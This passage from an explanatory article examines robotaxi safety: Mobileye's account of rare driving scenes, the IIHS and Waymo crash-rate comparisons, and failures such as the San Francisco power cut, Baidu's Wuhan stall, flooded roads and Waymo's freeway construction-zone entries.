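and the network learns the scene reliably only when *T* is at least about 1/(*dp*²). If a scene is ten times rarer, the network needs 100 times as many examples, although the fleet needs only ten times as many miles to meet it once. Under Zipf's law with *β* = 1.25, halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 32 times if a single sighting were enough.

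The result applies to a small artificial network. The construction also allows the correct answers for different rare scenes to be unrelated, so learning one may not help with another. On a real road, a car that has learned to avoid a fallen ladder has probably learned something about fallen branches. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that large networks do worse than the formula implies. The slow improvement they set out to explain was observed in language models, not in driving.

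### Searching for rare cases

Mobileye's remedy is to search for failures instead of waiting for more data to reduce them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, use the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If a system fails whenever this happens, the failure hardly affects its average error, because the scene is so rare. Ordinary training minimises that average. Mobileye wants to minimise the error on the worst kind of scene:

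minimise over *θ* the largest value, over all *s*, of E[*ℓ* | *s*],

where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable parameters, *s* for a kind of scene that somebody can describe in words, and E[*ℓ* | *s*] for the average error across many variations of that scene. Averaging within each kind stops one mislabelled picture from dominating the training.

A tool called Meteor carries out the search. It examines a failure and proposes a cause, for example that the system fails to detect pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden. It then looks through millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, such as people in draped clothing or with their feet behind a car bonnet. If the system does clearly worse on these than on average, Meteor treats the cause as confirmed and passes the scenes on for training. When it finds too few scenes, a generative model makes more.

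Fleets could collect enough data to matter even in the second invented world. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), more than 8 million vehicles upload data every day. If each drove 30 miles a day, together they would cover a billion miles in a little over four days, and a typical kind of surprise would turn up about twice a week. But people drive most of these cars, and a driver who calmly steers round a strange object leaves little sign that a robotaxi would have hit it. The hard part is therefore finding the useful moments. According to Tech Brew, Laura Major, the head of the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1 per cent of its fleet's data is helpful.

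Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim that the long tail of rare situations is "huge, but it is enumerable" with the right tools. But Mobileye does not use Meteor to pursue "black swan" events, which are combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable. The claim therefore covers only the part of the tail that repeats, and Mobileye gives no figures for how large that part is or how much Meteor has reduced failures.

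### Reasoning about new cases

Edwin Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, thinks collecting cases is the wrong approach. In an interview with Tech Brew, he compared it to Pokémon and said it fails because "you're always encountering new situations all the time". A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little but can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Olson wants vehicles to reason similarly from a general understanding of how people behave, which he says would take far less data than "rote memorization".

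If this worked, cars would face fewer kinds of surprise, because a car that can reason its way past one blocked road can probably get past many others. The evidence so far is modest, since the language model that chose manoeuvres for a hand-written planner helped in unusual scenes but sometimes left the car stuck. Teenagers are also a doubtful example to follow, since new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. New drivers evidently learn a good deal from the situations they meet, so a car that reasons well would still benefit from a large collection of cases.

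### When slowing down is enough, and when it isn't

A car can also respond safely to a situation it does not understand. Olson's example of a surprise is a person walking down the street with a disco ball. The car can give that person plenty of room without recognising the disco ball. Halving the car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives the software more time.

This works equally well however many kinds of surprise there are. Suppose a car in the second world notices 84 per cent of surprises, and slowing or stopping is safe in 90 per cent of those. It deals safely with about 76 per cent of all surprises from its first day, whereas fixing each kind after meeting it removed only 1 per cent of the risk in 10 million miles. These percentages are invented, but they show why Koopman emphasises detecting surprise so strongly. The car can also ask for help, though this does not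 guarantee safety. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that improperly passed a stopped school bus, which Koopman attributes to a remote assistant.

A car should not stop in a fast lane, at a junction or just beyond a blind bend, or anywhere that is itself dangerous, such as a level crossing, a road with rising floodwater or a street full of smoke. In these places it has to understand the situation well enough to keep moving, which requires Olson's kind of reasoning or prior training on similar scenes. Even on a quiet street, a stationary car may delay people trying to escape a fire.

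Stopping can also be safe for one car but harmful when many do it together. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how the San Francisco power cut stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis. The calculations for the two worlds assume that surprises are independent, which isn't true in a power cut. A fleet could pass thousands of single broken traffic lights without its operator learning what happens when every light in a district goes out at once.

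## What the record on public roads shows

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human at the wheel for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. They have also stalled in a power cut, driven into floodwater and driven between cones into road works. The crash rates mostly describe ordinary city driving, while these failures happened when a favourable condition disappeared.

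Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's crash dashboard had listed 572 crashes involving self-driving vehicles that year by 19 November, and that 536 of them involved a Waymo car. Waymo's large share mostly reflects the size of its fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but that its crash rate per mile has been falling.

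### An outside comparison

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and the human drivers about 222 billion. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

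Deciding which crashes to count was hard, because companies had to report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, while around half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each self-driving crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the examples of a crash that set off an airbag, which counted, and one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene, which did not. The researchers kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of the crashes they kept, and 64 of those cars were driverless.

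Those 64 crashes amount to about 1.3 per million miles, against 4 for human drivers. People driving the same distance would have had about 200 crashes, so the driverless cars had about 68 per cent fewer. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 49 to 82, or 59 to 75 per cent fewer. The result depends more on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report than on chance. If they had wrongly excluded as many driverless crashes as they counted, the difference would shrink to 36 per cent.

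The study found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven ones, contrary to the suspicion that robotaxis' overcautious braking causes other drivers to run into them. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did.

The study gives a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate crashes per mile for Zoox or Tesla robotaxis.

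### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent rarer, and those that seriously injured or killed somebody were 95 per cent rarer.

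Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that increase, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the gap would narrow from 82 to 74 per cent. IIHS instead accounted for underreporting by removing minor crashes from the self-driving count.

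Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Because three is so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to measure their rate reliably.

The two comparisons mostly agree, but there are large exceptions.

| City | IIHS: crashes people would report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with an injury, to June 2026 |
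|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Austin is easy to explain because Waymo had driven little there by 2024, but San Francisco is harder. In Waymo's figures, its own injury rate in San Francisco is close to its rate elsewhere, but the human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, more than three times that for Phoenix. Much of San Francisco's 90 per cent therefore depends on how Waymo estimates human crashes in the areas it serves. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may be misleading instead, because people don't report crashes to the police consistently. If San Franciscans report fewer of their minor crashes, IIHS would have underestimated the human rate. Both explanations may be partly right, and the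 size of Waymo's advantage in the city remains uncertain.

Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its earlier analyses. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage data but chose its own method, and still found a large overall advantage.

The everyday unpredictability of people on city streets has not stopped Waymo's cars from doing much better than the average driver, which bears on Gigerenzer's claim that self-driving cars need more predictable people. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. Such crashes often begin when somebody runs a light or steps out unexpectedly. The cars did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

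### Whether avoiding bad weather explains the gap

A critic can object that Waymo parks its cars when driving is dangerous, while the human figures include everyone who drove through storms. A short calculation can show how much this could affect the comparison.

Let *s* be the share of human miles driven in conditions that robotaxis avoid, and suppose those miles are *k* times as dangerous as the rest. Suppose also that in all other conditions the robotaxi is exactly as safe as a person. The robotaxi will still seem safer by a fraction *g*, where

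*g* = 1 − 1/(1 − *s* + *sk*), so *k* = 1 + *g*/[*s*(1 − *g*)].

If robotaxis avoid 5 per cent of human miles, equivalent to 18 average days of driving a year, then a gap of 68 per cent requires *k* to be about 43. The next table gives *k* for other shares and gaps.

| Share of human miles avoided | *k* needed for a 35% gap (San Francisco, IIHS) | *k* needed for a 68% gap (all cities, IIHS) | *k* needed for an 82% gap (injuries, Waymo) |
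|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 43 | 92 |
| 10% | 6 | 22 | 47 |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Rain makes crashes more likely, but far less than 43 times as likely, so avoiding bad weather could explain only a small part of the gap. If the avoided miles were three times as dangerous as the others, a fair comparison would give 65 per cent instead of 68. The San Francisco figure is more open to this objection, but the avoided miles would still have to be both common and very dangerous to explain it.

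The calculation does not account for other differences between the groups. IIHS matched drivers by region and year, but the mix of roads within a region also matters because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If the human total includes many freeway miles, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. Time of day could bias the result in either direction. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because its source for human mileage gives only yearly averages.

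The mix of drivers probably matters most. The human figures include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, to use an illustrative figure, Waymo's 68 per cent advantage would fall to 36 per cent against them. The average driver is still the right comparison for estimating how a city's crash rate would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive driver should expect a smaller benefit.

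Human-driven cars are also older on average. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, cited by Waymo, the company's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the latest human-driven models and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

None of these studies reports a crash rate for rain, fog or darkness. In an earlier study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding reported that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were about five times as high for self-driving vehicles as for human-driven ones. But they compared crash reports without knowing how many miles each group drove at those hours, and the crashes dated from 2022 or earlier. A fleet that did much of its driving at dusk would look more dangerous by this method even if it drove well. The finding is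 a reason to publish mileage by time of day, but it is weak evidence about the cars now in service.

Waymo's comparison provides no evidence about snow, because its five cities get hardly any. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Remote staff were also available throughout. The crash figures therefore can't show how safe the cars would be without the maps and remote staff.

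### The San Francisco power cut

The best-known case of robotaxis losing a favourable condition came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that robotaxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped at dark traffic signals, some in the middle of the junction, where other drivers had to swerve round them.

InsideEVs explains that the cars stopped while they waited for overloaded remote staff to answer their requests for confirmation. The cars could recognise an unlit traffic signal, and the weather did not cause the problem.

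The stalled cars then blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may need to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each car separately from a remote location. A fleet can therefore get stuck even when staff could easily free any of its cars if it had stalled alone.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Besides the update that lets cars cross dark junctions with fewer checks, it promised better emergency procedures and new training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. That explanation is partly fair, since human drivers were stuck too, but they did not have to wait for remote approval to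 cross a dark junction.

Koopman wants companies to plan for earthquakes, and said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis will cope with one.

### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, its largest fleet.

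Police reported no injuries, but some cars stopped on busy ring roads, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into them. Passengers could open the doors, though some were afraid to step out into fast traffic. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one passenger said the car repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times.

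The likely cause is a lost connection. A later article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), reports that the cars stopped where they were after losing contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre. Baidu has not confirmed this. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

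If the explanation is right, Baidu's cars needed their connection even to find a safe place to stop, which a Level 4 car is supposed to do by itself. A draft Chinese national standard that officials completed in June 2026 would require a self-driving system to handle the situation with its on-board equipment when communications become unreliable or remote assistance fails.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service for four months. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that the government also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and started again in July. When Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, they mostly served outlying districts with simpler traffic and avoided the crowded centre. The company therefore responded to a failure of support partly by choosing more orderly roads.

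### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the current carried it away. More than four inches of rain had fallen at the city's airport that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, states that the car detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defined the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow down for such water without stopping. Slowing down could not keep the car safe once the water was deep enough to move it, although it is a sensible response to a puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash.

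The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate but did not improve how they drove in floods. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

This was not enough to keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater when storms returned later in May, and one in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes the wider shutdown that followed.

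Flooding stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell downtown, nearly as much as the city normally gets in the whole month. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, but it did not suspend the service until after 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck. The mayor counted at least five, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour in a flooded junction before staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car that blocked traffic on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard.

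Waymo resumed service the next day. It acted sooner for the following storm, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, without saying when it would resume. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company said, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also wanted to keep the streets clear for emergency crews.

Like Waymo, the mayor treated the storm as a bad time to drive, asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel. But people who had to travel could still choose to, and could pick a route around the water. Passengers who rely on robotaxis lost the service when walking or cycling was least attractive.

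### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to closures.

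On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car might detect the cones but still drive through them to avoid a lorry.

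Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée when it drove through a construction zone that month. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. This time a software update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

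Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo began to resume operations on 25 June, according to its recall report. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives July, and UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, gives the end of July. The later dates may refer to rides for the public after a period of limited driving. Whichever date is correct, the repair lasted less than five months.

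On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter, an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

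Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". The first point is true but only mildly reassuring, because the recall report and the DMV together describe just 16 entries into construction zones. Even if all 16 were independent and none ended in a collision, the risk of a collision could still be as high as about one in six per entry. Workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

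The second point doesn't fit the facts well. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in Phoenix, seven on a day in May and three on a day in November. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one is likely to cause the same error in the next.

Koopman approved of the ban and told The New York Times that Waymo's main loss would be access to airports, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in the same coverage that self-driving cars remain safer than human drivers and can identify everything on the road, but "many times" cannot understand context. In the traffic break, for example, the patrol cars were in plain sight, but the car needed to understand why they were driving slowly.

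### What went wrong in each case

The failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Event | Favourable condition that was missing | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | Working signals | Overwhelmed support |
| Wuhan stoppage | Connection to the company | Lost support, if reports are right |
| San Antonio flood | Clear weather | Hazard seen but misjudged |
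| Phoenix ramp closures | Orderly roads | Signs not recognised |
| Bay Area cones, May | Orderly roads | Zone not recognised, or misjudged |
| Interstate 280 traffic break | Orderly roads | Probably seen but misjudged |
| San Francisco floods | Clear weather | Not published |

Rain or fog did not block the sensors' view in any of the cases with a known cause. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, by contrast, the cameras lost their view in glare, fog or dust. Even the Phoenix cars that missed the closure signs probably had enough sensor data, because recognising a sign is a task for the software. Better cameras and lidar, which developers of all-weather cars emphasise, would have prevented few of these failures.

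Orderly roads and human support mattered more than clear weather. Although the floods came with rain, the San Antonio car detected the water, and its error was in how it responded. This partly supports Gigerenzer and Brooks, who argue that the hard part of driving is understanding what is going on, but it does not show that fixed rules would have done better. A rule to stop for deep water is easy to write, but the car would still have to judge the depth, and if it applied the rule too cautiously, it would stop for shallow puddles.

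Some failures happened in ordinary conditions. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after its robotaxis passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Buses stop like this every school day, so no reasonable operating limit would keep a city taxi away from them.

### Why the injury rate can be low despite the failures

Waymo argues on its safety page that its cars' crash rates would be higher if they could not handle many of the challenging situations people face. This is right about common hazards. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week regularly meets pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, and if it handled them badly, its injury rate would be higher.

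The argument is much weaker for rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in a thousand involves flooding, road works or something equally awkward, and that on those miles a robotaxi is ten times as likely as a person to injure somebody. On all other miles it is 82 per cent safer. For simplicity, let people have the same injury rate, *r*, on both kinds of mile. The robotaxi's overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.18*r* + 0.001 × 10*r* ≈ 0.19*r*,

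which makes it 81 per cent safer than a person. A serious weakness in unusual conditions would lower the headline figure by a single percentage point. The numbers are invented, but they show why a very good average cannot rule out a very bad response to floods.

The crash figures also leave out most of the harm that these failures did. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for half an hour without being hit adds nothing to Waymo's crash count, even if it delays an ambulance. A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo, so the figures include a driver hitting the stationary car but not two drivers colliding with each other while trying to get round it. Human crash statistics omit the same kinds of harm, but human drivers seldom leave dozens of cars standing in junctions at once.

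Waymo says it has also driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so its 82 and 95 per cent figures apply only to ordinary streets. They neither support nor contradict the DMV's judgement that Waymo's freeway driving was dangerous.

Withdrawing from bad conditions also keeps the injury rate low, though the selection calculation suggests that this effect is small. Withdrawal matters more because each time Waymo parks its fleet before a storm, nobody learns how the cars would have coped.

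Operators could settle much of this argument by publishing their miles by weather, time of day and type of road, along with how often their vehicles block lanes or enter closed areas. At present they don't even have to report total mileage. IIHS warns that the current reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, and that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.
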